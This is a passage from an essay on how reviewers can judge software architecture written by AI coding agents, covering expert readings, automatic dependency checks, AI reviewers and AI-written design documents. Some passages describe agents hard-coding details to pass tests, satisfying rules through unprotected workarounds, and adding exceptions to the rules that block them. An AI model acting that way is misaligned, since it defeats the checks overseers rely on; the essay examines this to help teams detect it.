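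Later assessments have been favorable. Sumner reports that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code in July and found signs of a Bun version newer than the latest regular release, which supports Sumner's account of the switch. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks other teams could repeat the process if they have a well-engineered project, a very strong test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well. These are good reasons to believe the port works, but neither Willison nor Gergely examined its new package boundaries.

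### What made expert reading possible?

Lattner could judge the compiler quickly because he already knew how compilers are usually built and why. He points out that they have clear layers, consistent names and an obvious standard of success. When he found an optimizer rereading assembly, he didn't need to ask what the team had intended. Sumner had an even better reference because he could compare each Rust file with the Zig file it came from.

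Web browsers also have published standards and a familiar division into parts, so an expert could read one in much the same way. Willison likens the compiler to FastRender, a browser built by agents at the company Cursor and announced in January 2026. The shop is a harder case because an expert in web applications would recognize its three layers but couldn't learn from a textbook which orders a temporary packer should see.

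The compiler's documents and public history also helped. Each of its 32 source directories has a design document, so a reader can find her way around without opening every file. But agents wrote these documents too, and the author warns in the README's only human-written paragraph that the documents may contain false claims.

Another compiler specialist reports such problems in Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026). According to the parser's document, the parser does no type checking during parsing, and the specialist comments that "no type checking" would be more accurate. The code also contains an optimization that avoids calculating the same value twice, but the machine code from a few tests showed no sign of it. Someone who read only the documents and the source would probably have believed that the optimization worked.

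Even with all this material, a reader can misjudge where a design came from. Shape of Code guessed that people had specified in detail how the parts should connect, and that the design documents were edited prompts. Carlini says that he specified only some aspects of the design, without going into detail, and that the agents wrote the documents because he had told them to keep notes for later sessions. This matters when a reviewer wants to know whether a strange boundary between parts reflects a requirement or an agent's habit.

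### Would another expert have said the same?

The experts who read the compiler broadly agreed about its structure. Shape of Code described the source as surprisingly well organized, based on a few hours of reading. Carlini thought the Rust code was reasonable but far below what an expert would write, which is consistent with Lattner's comparison to student work.

They agreed less about what was wrong. Lattner emphasized the optimizer and the system headers. For Shape of Code, the main weakness was that the compiler accepts many programs it should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. Lattner's list doesn't mention this, but it would have supported his argument. A test suite of working programs can't show whether a compiler rejects faulty ones. Csmith and YARPGen couldn't reveal the weakness either, since they generate only valid programs.

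The two also differed on where the code came from. Lattner said Claude had effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust, while Shape of Code searched elsewhere for some of the code's comments and found no matches. Both could be right, because a translation can keep a design and change all the comments.

Experts can differ like this without being unreliable. A few hours at 400 lines an hour covers perhaps 2% of the compiler, so two careful people could easily read different parts and find different flaws. A team therefore shouldn't treat one expert's list as complete.

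Judgements of quality also vary for much smaller pieces of code. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected about a third of the small human patches that their own projects had already merged. Ratings of a whole architecture could vary more, because reviewers also have to decide which qualities matter most. They could also vary less, because large structural faults may be easier to agree on. The compiler reviews can't show which is true, because nobody asked the reviewers to rate the same qualities on the same scale.

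These readers also knew that AI had written the code. Lattner saw hard-coded details as a sign that an agent was aiming to pass its tests. But human programmers hard-code things too, and he might have attributed the same shortcut in a student's compiler to ordinary haste.

Nobody planted known flaws in the compiler or in Bun to see whether Lattner, Sumner or anyone else would find them, so we can check some of the faults they reported but can't tell what share of the faults they missed. Researchers could take several compilers, some written by people and some by agents, and add a few structural faults to each, such as a part that bypasses the intermediate representation. Several experts would then review each compiler for the same number of hours without knowing who wrote it. The researchers would count the planted faults each expert found and the sound designs each expert wrongly criticized.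 Giving only half of the experts the design documents would show whether the documents help people find faults or merely reassure them.

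## Can automatic architecture checks replace human reading?

An expert with a few hours could read perhaps 2% of the compiler, but a program can list every import in a system that size within minutes. A conformance check compares that list with the dependencies the team intended, so it could find the shop's export without anybody opening the file. But somebody first has to write down the intended dependencies in a form that a program can compare with the code.

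### Comparing the plan with the code

A typical check has four steps:

1. A program reads every source file and records which files depend on which, mainly from their import lines.
2. The architect assigns each file to a part of the intended architecture, usually by folder. In the shop, every file in the folder `ui` belongs to the user interface.
3. The program counts the dependencies between each pair of parts and compares them with the ones the architect intended.
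4. It reports the differences, with the file and line behind each one.

A classic automatic architecture check is the reflexion model of Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (2001), which Ghimire and Damian cite as a tool for measuring the gap between a described and an implemented architecture. It classifies a dependency as a match if the architect intended it and the code has it, forbidden if the code has it but the architect didn't intend it, and missing if the architect intended it but the code lacks it.

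Suppose the shop's team has discovered its four error styles and adds a new part, `errors`, with one function that shows the "please try again" message. The architect adds an arrow from the service layer to this part and runs the comparison. With invented counts, the result might be:

| From | To | Intended? | Dependencies in the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | Service layer | Yes | 212 | Agreement |
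| Service layer | Data layer | Yes | 64 | Agreement |
| User interface | Data layer | No | 1 | Forbidden dependency |
| Service layer | Errors | Yes | 0 | Missing dependency |

The forbidden dependency is the export. A person could easily overlook it among 277 dependencies, but with this table she doesn't need to read the other 276. The missing dependency shows that the team built the errors part but no feature uses it yet.

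However, the comparison is coarse. If the gift card feature starts using the errors part, the count rises to 1 and the last row becomes an agreement, even though the other three features still handle errors in their own ways. The result also depends on how files are assigned to parts. If an agent puts a feature in a new folder called `exports`, its files belong to no part, and the comparison will skip them unless the program also reports unassigned files.

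### A rule that stops the build

An architect has to remember to run a reflexion model and read the result. A team can avoid that by writing each dependency rule as a test. ArchUnit, a free library for Java, lets programmers do this in something close to English. If the shop were written in Java, its rule might be:

```java
noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..ui..")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("..data..")
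```

In other words, no class in the user interface may depend on a class in the data layer. The rule runs with the ordinary tests whenever somebody proposes a change. The export would make it fail, with a message roughly like this:

```
Rule 'no classes that reside in a package '..ui..' should depend on
classes that reside in a package '..data..'' was violated (1 times):
Method <shop.ui.OrderExport.download()> calls method
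<shop.data.Orders.findAll()> in (OrderExport.java:31)
```

If the team's settings block any change with a failing test, the export can't merge. The reviewer doesn't need to know the rule, and the agent gets the test failure while it is still working on the feature.

But the rule checks imports, not permissions. An agent could satisfy it by adding a service-layer function that returns every order to any caller, then having the export call that function. The build would pass, but customers could still download every order. A reviewer should therefore look at how an agent repaired a violation, even when all the checks pass.

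### Layers at OpenAI

The OpenAI team that built a million-line system with agents relied heavily on such rules. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team split each business area into six ordered layers: types, configuration, repository, service, runtime and user interface. Dependencies may run in only one direction, and only between permitted layers. Functions that every area needs, such as authentication and usage measurement, enter through a single interface called Providers. Automatic checks reject any other dependency.

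The team also limited which layers may depend on which. A rule about direction alone would allow the shop's export, which runs in the right direction, from the user interface down toward the database, but breaks the design by skipping the service layer.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote these checks as well as the product. The team wrote the error messages to include instructions for fixing the violation. In the shop, such a message might be "The user interface may not import the data layer. Get orders from the order service, and pass it the signed-in user." The second sentence of the message also steers the agent away from the workaround with the unprotected function. The agent gets the instruction when it needs it, instead of relying on a long file it read at the start of the session.

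Lopopolo says companies usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but a team using agents needs it early. This is one team's account of its own product, and the team's company sells the agent. The account includes no count of violations and no comparison with a system built without the layers. Agents also kept copying weak patterns already in the code, so the layers didn't fully prevent drift. Lopopolo acknowledges that the team doesn't know how well the architecture will stay coherent over years.

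### What checkers miss and what teams leave broken

Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark by Pruijt and colleagues (2017) in which ten checkers found, on average, 77% of the dependencies in test code. Pruijt and colleagues also named ten kinds of dependency that are hard to detect. Code chosen to test checkers probably has more hard cases than ordinary code, and the tools may have improved since. But a checker that can't detect one way of calling other code will miss every violation of that kind. For example, a program can build the name of a module while it runs and then load it, which leaves no import line to find. If agents copied this technique from existing code, violations could spread without any check reporting them.

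Teams also leave many known violations in place. In an industrial study by Buckley and colleagues (2015), fewer than half of the violations a tool detected were gone four months later, and architects often changed the architectural model instead of the code. That may be right when the model is out of date, but it can also produce a clean report without improving the system.

Pinto and colleagues (2017) had a better result when they made the check part of continuous integration, the automatic process that builds and tests each change. Developers fixed the violations it found before each release. One likely reason is that a developer whose change has just failed a check is still working on it, whereas an architect with a list of old violations has to persuade somebody to alter code that works. The two studies covered different projects, though, so the difference could have other causes.

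Few teams had automatic architecture checks before agents arrived. In the survey of 395 developers, teams seldom compared their code with the architecture, and automatic comparison was even rarer. Schröder and Buchgeher (2019) found that architects in three industrial projects also had types of rules that common tools don't cover.

A team with no written rules can look for unusual dependencies instead. Maffort and colleagues (2016) used a project's version history to find likely violations, and on three systems 54% to 63% of their warnings were correct. This method assumes that most of the code follows the design. A system that agents built in a few weeks has little history to learn from, and its most common pattern may be the wrong one.

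### Rules that were broken from the start

Many teams now write dependency rules for agents in context files, often without any program to enforce them. Ghimire and Damian tested how well such rules match the code. They searched the context files of 3,346 open-source projects and found 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule. They could check only 176 of these, partly because some of the others named parts of the code that they couldn't match to folders. Splitting sentences that contained several rules and removing duplicates left 184 rules from 115 projects. A language model translated each rule into a precise list of folders and forbidden imports, one of the researchers reviewed the list, and an ordinary program then searched the code for those imports.

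At least 33 of the 184 rules (18%) were already broken when somebody wrote them. Nearly all of these stayed broken until the end of the study, while only four rules held at first and failed later. The true share of broken rules is probably higher, because the researchers examined 40 rules that the program had marked as intact and found that five were broken. The same context files were much more accurate about where things are, and an estimated 98% of the folders and files they mention match the code.

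In 26 of the 33 cases, all of the offending imports were older than the project's first context file, so the teams had apparently written down the architecture they wanted rather than one that had since decayed. One project told agents not to use Material UI, a library of interface components, because the team was removing it. The number of forbidden imports there fell from 132 to 74. Another project banned its business code from importing a standard data-handling library. It had 107 of these imports when somebody wrote the rule and 107 at the end.

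An agent working on the second project reads one sentence that forbids the import and can find 107 examples of it in the code. Ghimire and Damian suggest an experiment to test whether such agents follow the written rule or the existing code. In the meantime, they recommend that teams mark such rules as goals and list the current exceptions. An automatic check also needs that list so that it can ignore the 107 old imports and reject new ones. Otherwise, it would fail every build, and the team would soon switch it off.

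The researchers also looked for new violations in 7,480 commits that changed code covered by a rule. Five of the 1,728 commits with visible traces of an agent broke a rule (0.29%), as did nine of the other 5,752 (0.16%). Within the same projects, agent-assisted commits had 2.6 times the odds of breaking a rule, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 10.2. Agents could therefore be slightly better than people at following these rules, or several times worse. The researchers estimate that they would need about seven times as many commits to confirm a difference of this size. Some of those 5,752 commits probably involved agents too, since the automatic search missed a trace in 3 of the 53 that the researchers examined closely.

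If 0.29% is about right, forty commits by agents would have an 11% chance of including at least one violation. A reviewer would read about 345 diffs for each violation she found, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. A program applies the same check to every diff. This is a strong argument for automating the rules that a program can check, even if agents break them no more often than people do. The rate could be higher in projects like the shop if nobody has written the rules where agents can read them.

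### Having a model write the checks

If teams wrote few checks because writing them took too long, language models could help by writing them. *Language Models as Architectural Gatekeepers* tested this with 30 rules about six well-known design patterns. GPT-4o generated the rules in the style of real developers' discussions, and Codestral, a model specialized in code, wrote a test for each one. The tests ran on small example projects that implemented the patterns.

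Of the 30 tests, 29 compiled, 23 checked what the rule required and 19 passed. The researchers traced the failures to the tests, not to the example projects. For example, one rule required an adapter (a class that makes another class usable in a new place) to contain the class it wraps instead of inheriting from it. The test rejected correct code because it checked for inheritance from a different class, which the adapter was supposed to inherit from.

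Two of the 19 tests that passed checked something unrelated to their rule, so only 17 of the 30 worked and checked their rule. Those two are more dangerous than the 11 that failed, because somebody will investigate a failing test, while a passing one looks like evidence that the code follows the rule.

These models are old now, and the rules were artificial. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses newer models to turn whole context files into checks. The program reads each instruction together with the headings above it, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the rest of the system. A model rewrites the instruction as a complete sentence and decides whether it concerns commands, code style or architecture. A coding agent then writes a check, tries it on the project and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms.

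Some architectural rules can't become ordinary checks. For example, the context file of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, forbids components from using each other's storage keys (the names under which they save data). Applying this rule requires knowing which component owns each key. ContextCov gives such rules to a language model, which issues a warning but doesn't block the change. ContextCov produced 788 checks for 12 open-source Python projects. Of the 251 that concerned architecture, 93 (37%) needed a model's judgment.

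When Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code, they flagged 5,435 possible violations. People examined 384 of these and confirmed 83%, so about one in six was a false alarm. ContextCov interprets vague instructions strictly by design, even though this causes false alarms. For example, it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on every similar tool throughout the project. The 83% doesn't account for violations that the checks missed.

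Sharma then gave an agent 300 programming tasks in these projects. With only the written instructions, 67.0% of its final changes had no violations. With feedback from the checks, 88.3% had no violations, and none of the remaining violations were architectural. When a second model reviewed the changes instead, only 50.3% had no violations.

This comparison favors ContextCov because the checks that guided the agent also scored its results. A model also wrote the context files from the projects' documentation, and files written by busy developers may be vaguer. The projects' functional tests are a more independent measure. By that measure, the agent solved 57.3% of the tasks with the checks and 53.0% without them, so following the rules didn't make its code work less often.

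### Asking a model to judge the code

A language model can also compare code directly with a written decision. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), using architecture decision records, which are short documents that state a decision and the reasons for it. They extracted 1,317 accepted decisions from 109 projects. Four small open models judged whether the code followed each decision, broke it or didn't show either way.

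People checked a sample of 305 decisions and found that the models had judged 83% to 91% of them correctly. The most accurate model found 88% of the violated decisions, and 93% of the decisions it flagged as violated actually were. It did worse on decisions that can't be checked from the code, such as how a team should work or how much a service may cost. It recognized only 69% of these and gave a verdict on the rest. Of the cases that at least one of the four models got wrong, 42% involved infrastructure and deployment, and 26% involved broad design principles.

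These figures don't show whether a model would find the shop's export. Each model saw only the five pieces of code that a search had ranked as most similar to the decision, and the people who checked the answers worked from the same material. For a decision that all orders must come through the service layer, the most similar code is probably the service layer itself, which complies. A model could judge those five pieces correctly and never see the export. Current agents can search a whole codebase, but this study didn't test how well they do this.

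Import checks and model judges also seem to miss different things. In the task-manager experiment in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, services weren't allowed to call each other directly. In 11 of 90 trials, the import check found no violation but a model gave the program 5 or less out of 10 for following the rules. In some of these programs the router coordinated the services, and in others a service received another service as a parameter when it was created. Either way, the services bypassed the event bus without a forbidden import. In another trial, the model gave full marks to a program in which the check had found a forbidden import.

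Ratings from different models don't agree much either. When a second model rated 30 of the programs again, its scores for following the rules had a correlation of 0.37 with the first model's and were 1.3 points higher on average. A team could let import checks block changes and use a model's ratings to decide which code a person should review.

### Which design questions can become rules?

A question is suitable for an automatic rule if a program can find the answer in the code without knowing what the owner wants. The shop's architect might divide up her questions like this:

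| Question | Can a program answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the user interface import the data layer? | Yes, mostly from the import lines |
| Does every file belong to a known part? | Yes, from the folders |
| Does every feature use the shared error message? | Partly. It can check that each feature calls the function, but not that it does so at the right moment |
| Does this function belong in the service layer? | Partly. A model can flag doubtful cases for a person |
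| Are these the right parts? | No |

Reviewers can't use a program to answer the last question because a conformance check measures only how closely the code follows the plan. Code that follows a bad plan exactly still gets a perfect result on the check.

Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards for other companies, and each new partner requires changes in the user interface, the service layer and the data layer. Every change follows the rules, but it might still be better to give each partner its own module, so that a developer could add or remove one without touching the rest. The project's history would show that the same groups of files keep changing together, which suggests that the boundaries are in the wrong place. Whether they are worth moving depends on if the owner expects two more partners or fifty, and she may never have written that down.

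Strict rules can make a poor division of the code harder to correct, since agents will keep adding code that depends on it. A developer who has to work around the same boundary every week will probably complain, while an agent may just fix the violation and carry on. The team can watch for poor boundaries by counting how often agents break each rule. Sharma points out that when a check blocks a change, either the change is wrong or the instruction needs updating.

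### Who checks the rules?

When agents write the rules as well as the code, somebody has to review the rules. This takes far less reading than reviewing the code, because a million-line system might need only a few dozen rules, but it isn't trivial. In Ghimire and Damian's study, the program reported 51 rules as broken from the start, but closer inspection confirmed only 33. For most of the other 18, the model had mistranslated what the rule's author meant, for example by leaving out an exception, even though one of the researchers had reviewed every translation. Among 80 rules that seemed to hold, the researchers found only two inaccurate translations.

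A reviewer should therefore check the rule as well as the code when a rule reports a violation. If a rule has never reported one, she can test it by deliberately violating it. For example, she can import the data layer into the user interface in a throwaway copy of the shop, then run the build. If the build passes, the rule doesn't work. This takes a few minutes, and a similar check would probably have exposed the two tests in Lucena's experiment that passed while checking the wrong thing.

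She also has to control who can change the rules later. ContextCov keeps its checks in a file, where developers can read, edit or switch them off before using them. At OpenAI, agents write the checks and the settings for running them, and often merge their own changes without human review. If a rule blocks a feature, an agent could add an exception for that feature, and the build would pass.

A team can prevent this by requiring a particular person to approve every change to the rules and their exceptions, even if agents merge everything else. Sharma recommends treating context files as strictly as the files that control the automatic build. For each proposed exception, the architect can ask why the feature couldn't follow the rule. The reason may be that the agent took a shortcut or that the boundary is in the wrong place.

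## Can AI reviewers and AI-written design documents help people judge a system?

A dependency rule can block a forbidden import, but it doesn't show a reviewer what a system does or why its parts are where they are. AI can help her find out by reviewing the code and pointing out what looks wrong, or by writing a description of the system for her to read instead of the code. Either one saves her time only if she can tell how far to rely on it.

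### What AI reviewers comment on

At the company that He and colleagues followed, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests by 2026. To examine what such reviewers contribute, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation concerned particular lines of a change, and a language model sorted the opening comments by type.

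More than 95% of the AI agents' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. About half of people's comments also suggested improvements. When people reviewed code written by a person, they used 31% of their comments to ask what the change was for or why its author had made it that way. Another 4% to 6% shared knowledge of the project, such as an existing file to follow. Comments like these can expose structural problems. For example, asking why the shop's export reads the data layer directly could have led a reviewer to the breach.

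On agents' code, the share of questions fell to 17%. Reviewers may have doubted that an agent could give them a useful reason.

Of the 88,011 pieces of replacement code that agents suggested, the study classified only 658 (0.7%) as concerning effects on the system beyond the changed lines, and developers adopted 6.5% of those. People made too few suggestions of this kind to show whether they do better. The study also left out comments on a pull request as a whole, where a reviewer would be more likely to discuss how the change fits into the system.

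### How often developers follow the advice

Developers adopted 56.5% of the replacement code that people suggested and 16.6% of what agents suggested. Agents made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about the same number from each, roughly 14,500 from people and 14,600 from agents. But the agents' suggestions took more work to sort, because developers passed over about 73,000 of them, compared with about 11,000 from people.

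Agents outdid people most clearly on defects, where developers adopted roughly 5,500 fixes suggested by agents and 330 suggested by people. This count would miss defects that people described without writing a fix, which may happen often.

Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 agent suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. About 29% were wrong. In another 24%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the adoption rate understates how much agents help.

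Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that agents started ended after the first comment. On human-written code, about a quarter of all agent-started conversations got no reply but did have a related code change, so developers hadn't ignored every comment they left unanswered. Roughly six in ten had neither a reply nor a related change, and the record doesn't show whether developers considered those comments or never read them.

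Review conversations averaged about 1.97 comments when people reviewed agents' code, 11.8% more than the average of about 1.76 when they reviewed human code. Some of the increase may come from agents replying to every remark. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one.

The researchers compared 111 measures of each file before and after 8,985 adopted suggestions. On average, agents' suggestions added 0.24 lines and raised a file's total cyclomatic complexity by 0.044, while people's added 0.09 lines and lowered complexity by 0.063. These differences are statistically significant but tiny. It would take about 23 adopted agent suggestions to add one path through the code. Some of those paths are probably worth having, because adding a missing permission check also creates one. The measures cover single files,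 so they can't show whether the advice improved a project's architecture or security.

### Can a model score a design?

Researchers also use models to grade whole programs. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 480 vague requests for software, based on real open-source projects in 12 programming languages. The agents could question a simulated customer before building anything. A model then read each finished program alongside the original project, without running either, and scored the new program's design from 0 to 1.

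The model is instructed to act as a senior code reviewer and judge the new program on its own merits, whether or not it resembles the original. It considers whether the code's organization suits the size of the project, whether different parts of the code handle different jobs, and whether the program interface is robust. It also looks for code that the agent fitted too closely to particular cases. It must then justify the score in two to five sentences that name specific classes, methods and files, so a person can open those files and check whether the criticism is fair.

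The design scores measure something that tests don't. Programs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same average design score (36.5 and 37.5 out of 100), but GPT-5.5's passed 37% of the test cases and Sonnet's passed 22%. Programs by MiniMax-M2.5 passed fewer than 1% and still averaged 23 for design.

It is less clear whether the scores measure good design. Three graduate annotators independently scored 200 of the programs, and the model's design scores correlated at 0.47 with their average. The model typically differed from them by about 18 points out of 100. That is nearly as large as the 21-point gap between the best and worst of the six coding models, so a single score is weak evidence about a single program. An average over hundreds of programs is more reliable, provided the model doesn't consistently score too high or too low.

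The annotators also disagreed considerably with each other. A standard formula for the reliability of averaged ratings implies that even a model that judged design perfectly could have reached a correlation of only about 0.8 with them. Peng and colleagues don't describe the annotators as experts, so the test can't show how well the model would agree with experienced architects. A team could reasonably respond to a low score by looking at the files named with it, but shouldn't skip files because of a high score.

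### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

An AI reviewer helps most if it tends to miss different things from the agent that wrote the code. Suppose an agent leaves a permission check out of each of ten features. A reviewer that finds 70% of missing checks, regardless of who wrote the code, would miss about three. But if the reviewing model overlooks the same situations as the writing model, it could miss all ten, even if it finds 70% of the missing checks in code by other authors.

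Agents reviewed agent-written code in 928 of the conversations that Zhong and colleagues collected, and in 94% of those the same agent had written it. Having another company's model review the code may help only partly. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three equally tempting wrong answers, independent mistakes would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models made strongly correlated errors even across companies. The study did not test code review, where the overlap could be larger or smaller.

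A model can still find some of its own mistakes, as the models in *Broken by Default* did when asked to look for security problems in their own programs.

Two models can also make the same mistake because they lack the same information. For example, any model that hasn't been given the owner's table of roles may approve a staff page that shows the shop's temporary packers more than they should see. Giving the reviewer that table would help, but adding a third model that also lacks it wouldn't.

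A team can use its own history to estimate how often different models miss the same faults. It collects faults that people, including customers, found in agent-written code, restores the code as it was before each fix, and has several models review it. A second model is worth paying for if it finds most of the faults that the first model misses when reviewing its own code.

### How much design does a recovered document carry?

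To understand a system, a reviewer needs a description of it, not only a list of its faults. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had models write such descriptions for existing projects. The models received a list of which parts depend on which, along with files such as the project's introduction and build settings, but not the full source code. From these they wrote a statement of what the software's owners presumably wanted, a list of requirements and an architecture document.

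The researchers then tested whether an agent could rebuild 29 small Python libraries from these documents. In every run, the agent received the recovered statement of intent, 30% of the original tests and the names of the parts that the tests use. In half the runs, it also received the requirements and the architecture document.

The agent passed 35.8% of the hidden tests with the extra documents and 33.7% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with the documents, it divided the code into modules more like the original programmers had. The researchers measured this with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the agent's modules that match original ones) and recall (the share of the original modules that the agent created). Suppose a library has ten modules that the agent hasn't been told about, and the agent creates eight, six of which match. Its precision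 is 75%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. With the documents, the average F1 score rose from 0.54 to 0.63, mainly because the agent created more of the original modules.

The documents therefore contained some of the design information that the tests didn't, although it may have been little more than a list of modules. Sas and colleagues also measured whether the agent grouped functions and classes the same way as the original. It did no better with the extra documents (0.88) than without them (0.92). They think the documents convey how to divide the system, and not only what to call the parts, because documents that named more modules didn't help more. Neither measure covers which module may call which, or why, and an architecture reviewer needs to know both.

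A model also rated the documents for 1,000 projects on a scale of 1 to 5, using the same dependency lists and project files as evidence. The best of three generators scored 4.3 for consistency and 4.1 for clarity but only 3.0 for correctness. The worst scored 3.9 for clarity and 2.1 for correctness. If these ratings are roughly right, the errors are hard for readers to notice, because the documents are too clear to arouse suspicion. Requirements for qualities such as security and performance scored 2.5 at best. The generator that wrote the least got the best ratings on everything except completeness.

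The ratings barely changed when the researchers repeated them, so the judge was consistent, but it may still have been wrong. The judge was an OpenAI model and gave its lowest scores to documents by another OpenAI model, so at least it didn't favor its own company's work.

Even an accurate document of this kind describes the system as it is, including any departures from the intended design. For the shop, it would show an arrow from the user interface to the data layer, because the export added that dependency. A reviewer who knows the dependency rule would spot the breach far more easily in a diagram of three boxes than by looking for one import among forty diffs. But a newcomer, or an agent given the document as guidance, might mistake the arrow for part of the design.

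### Drafting documents from recorded intentions

An agent can describe intentions more reliably if people have recorded them. Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, tested this approach at a large industrial company. An agent drafts an architecture document from diagrams of the whole system, a catalog with one approved name for each part, a template, and a folder of requirements and other material about the feature. The agent must mark gaps instead of filling them with plausible text. Two people then review and sign every document.

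The researchers compared 13 unreviewed drafts with 19 documents that people had written before the company introduced the tools:

| Quality | People's documents | Agent's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 78% | 100% |
| Consistency | 55% | 93% |
| Traceability | 44% | 79% |

Traceability is how well a reader can connect a decision to the requirement and reasons behind it. The agent had no access to the company's issue tracker, so seven of its 13 drafts contained no reference to a ticket. All 13 also scored lower because a first draft can't show how a decision changed over time.

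The agent had an easier task than the original writers because it recreated documents for features that already had rich background material. A single model from the same family as the agent's main models gave all the scores, and it could see which documents an agent had written. The scores measured how well the documents recorded decisions, not whether the decisions were right. For example, 12 of the 13 drafts got full marks for naming the alternatives to each decision, but the template requires at least one rejected alternative, so full marks don't show that anyone considered it.

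Thirteen architects and engineers at the company then each spent about half an hour producing and reviewing a draft before being interviewed. Eleven said they would not accept a document that no human had reviewed. They had good reason, since nine of the thirteen found or suspected at least one error in their drafts. One draft described the wrong component. The four who noticed no errors lacked both knowledge of the feature and time to review.

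Nine people accepted the draft largely as it was, so at least five accepted a draft in which they had found or suspected an error. The time limit explains some of this, and one person said they would normally review every line, but people also face time limits during busy weeks at work.

One participant warned that people try to avoid reviewing these documents because they look so professional. This is one person's opinion, but the scores suggest how it could happen. The quality of people's documents varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19.2 points, so readers could take sloppiness as a sign to be careful. The standard deviation for the agent's drafts was only 3.8 points. If nearly every document looks equally good, reviewers can't use appearance to decide where to spend their time.

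Reviewing the drafts also changed what people looked for. One participant used to ask whether a solution would work in production but now checks "whether the arrow is correct". Another estimated that reading, understanding and correcting a draft takes at least a day. A team that saves days of writing may therefore need some of that time to check the document before anyone can use it to judge the design.

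### Checking a summary without reading all the code

A program can do the first part of this checking. Klatt and colleagues automatically compare every name in a draft with the catalog and look for gaps that the agent has marked. Sas and colleagues found that most of the diagrams that failed to display had an arrow to an undefined part, which a program can detect just as easily. But a document can pass such checks and still be wrong about how the system's parts relate. For example, the context files that Ghimire and Damian studied were much more reliable about file locations than about dependencies between parts.

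How a reviewer can check the rest depends on the kind of claim. For the shop, a summary might contain these:

| Claim in the summary | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The order service checks who placed an order before returning it | Open the function and read it |
| The user interface never calls the data layer | List the imports |
| Every read of an order passes a permission check | Search for all the reads and trace each one |
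| Orders go through when the stock check fails because the owner prefers that | Ask the owner, or find where she said so |

The first kind is quick to check if the agent gives the file and line for each claim. A citation for the third kind can mislead. The agent will probably cite a function that does check permission, but that is no evidence about the export. For such claims, the reviewer should look for a counterexample instead of opening the cited file.

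She can check ordinary claims by sampling. Suppose the summary makes 200 claims that she could trace to a file, and she checks 30 at random, which takes two and a half hours at five minutes each. If all 30 are true, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about a tenth of the 200 are false. That could still mean more than a dozen false claims, and if only one is false, her sample has just a 15% chance of including it. She should therefore sample the claims about how the shop formats its pages but check every claim about permissions.

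Sampling claims from the summary can't reveal what it leaves out. If the agent never mentioned the export, all 200 claims could be true and she still wouldn't learn about it. To find omissions, she needs a list from another source, such as every web address the running shop responds to. She can then look for each address in the summary, and would find that the export's is missing.

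## Should people review something other than the code?

Reviewers need time to trace permissions, test rules and check summaries, but they often still have a queue of pull requests to approve. Engineers disagree about whether reviewers should spend their time on that queue. Some want people to keep reading every change, and would make changes smaller or fewer to allow it. Others want people to concentrate on purpose, design and the riskiest changes. A few teams no longer require anyone to look at code before it merges.

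### Keep reading, but make the changes smaller

Some companies that use agents heavily could still read every change. At the company He and colleagues studied, each developer would read about 2,700 lines a month if reviews were shared equally (44.3 pull requests at the median size of 61 lines). That would take less than seven hours at 400 lines an hour. The real total is higher because a few very large changes add many lines without affecting the median.

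Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that teams caused much of the strain themselves. Researchers had long recommended small changes, clear descriptions, automatic checks before a person looks, and reviewers who know the code. But in a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% always wrote a detailed description of the change. Houck works at DX, a developer-productivity company, whose data show that the median pull request grew by 64%. He also cites research in which developers wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review, or roughly 12 hours a month, so seven hours of reading would fit within that time.

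A team can also slow its agents down. Chen and Stratton found that companies produced more code without completing features measurably faster, so the team might lose less than it expects.

Smaller changes don't make structural faults easier to see, though. Each of the shop's forty features was already small enough to read properly. Splitting every feature in two would give reviewers 3,160 pairs of diffs to compare instead of 780, and a shorter diff still wouldn't show the export's missing permission check.

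### Hold the discussion before the code exists

Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer at Thoughtworks, argued with Houck on a conference panel and then published a reply. Both want engineers to share knowledge, teach junior colleagues and agree on the architecture. Houck fears that teams will lose these benefits if they automate review. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) asks why teams wait until the code is finished to do these things.

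She argues that if agents write ten times as much code and a senior engineer must review every line, the company will only create a backlog. She would instead have engineers work in pairs, design together at a whiteboard before anyone instructs an agent, and turn important constraints into automatic checks. People would still review some code, such as fundamental architectural changes, changes at sensitive security boundaries, and anything the team feels unsure about.

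Houck and Laycock disagree less than this suggests. Houck approves of Meta's RADAR, which merges some low-risk changes without human review, and Laycock keeps people reviewing the high-risk ones. They disagree mostly about the ordinary changes in between, and about where engineers learn how the system works.

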